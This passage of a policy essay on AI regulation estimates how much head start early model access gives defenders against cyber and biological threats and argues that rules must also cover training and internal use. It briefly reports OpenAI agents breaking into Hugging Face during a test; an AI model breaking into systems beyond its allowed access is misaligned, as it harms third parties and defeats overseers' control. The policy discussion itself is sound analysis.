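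Commey's formula for a defender's head start, from the discussion of open-weight models, gives a rough idea of the difference. The table uses the same rate as before for adversaries finding a substitute (0.95 a year) and changes only the time defenders need. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about a year, and Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process.

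| Defence | Average time to deploy | Head start with a 4-month window | Head start with no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | 6 months | 42% | 68% |
| Vaccine at Covid-19 speed | 1 year | 25% | 51% |
| Ordinary new drug | 7.5 years | 4% | 12% |

These are illustrations, and they probably make biological defence look easier than it is, because they assume that defenders know what to prepare for. A programmer can find the flaw that an attacker would use, but a vaccine maker can't know which of many possible viruses someone might build. Early access could still help with monitoring outbreaks, as most of the American biosecurity board believed about the H5N1 papers, and approved researchers can already use Mythos 5 for biology. But a developer could not count on a few months of such work to make a dangerous biological ability safe for public release. It might have to block that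 ability for everyone outside a vetted group for years, which no developer of open weights can do.

Early access is even less useful against loss of control, because the danger can arise before a model leaves the company. A law that applied only to public releases would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, that safeguards must also cover risky non-public uses of advanced models. He also told Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

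Amodei moved in the same direction during the year. His June proposal was mainly about blocking releases, while his November proposal, made after the summer's incidents, also covered training and internal use. Under the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, licensed assessors would also judge whether the largest developers have adequate safeguards for using their own models internally, according to Amuse on X's partisan newsletter *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Rules on training and internal use would be harder to enforce than rules on releases, because outsiders can see a launch but not what a model does before it.
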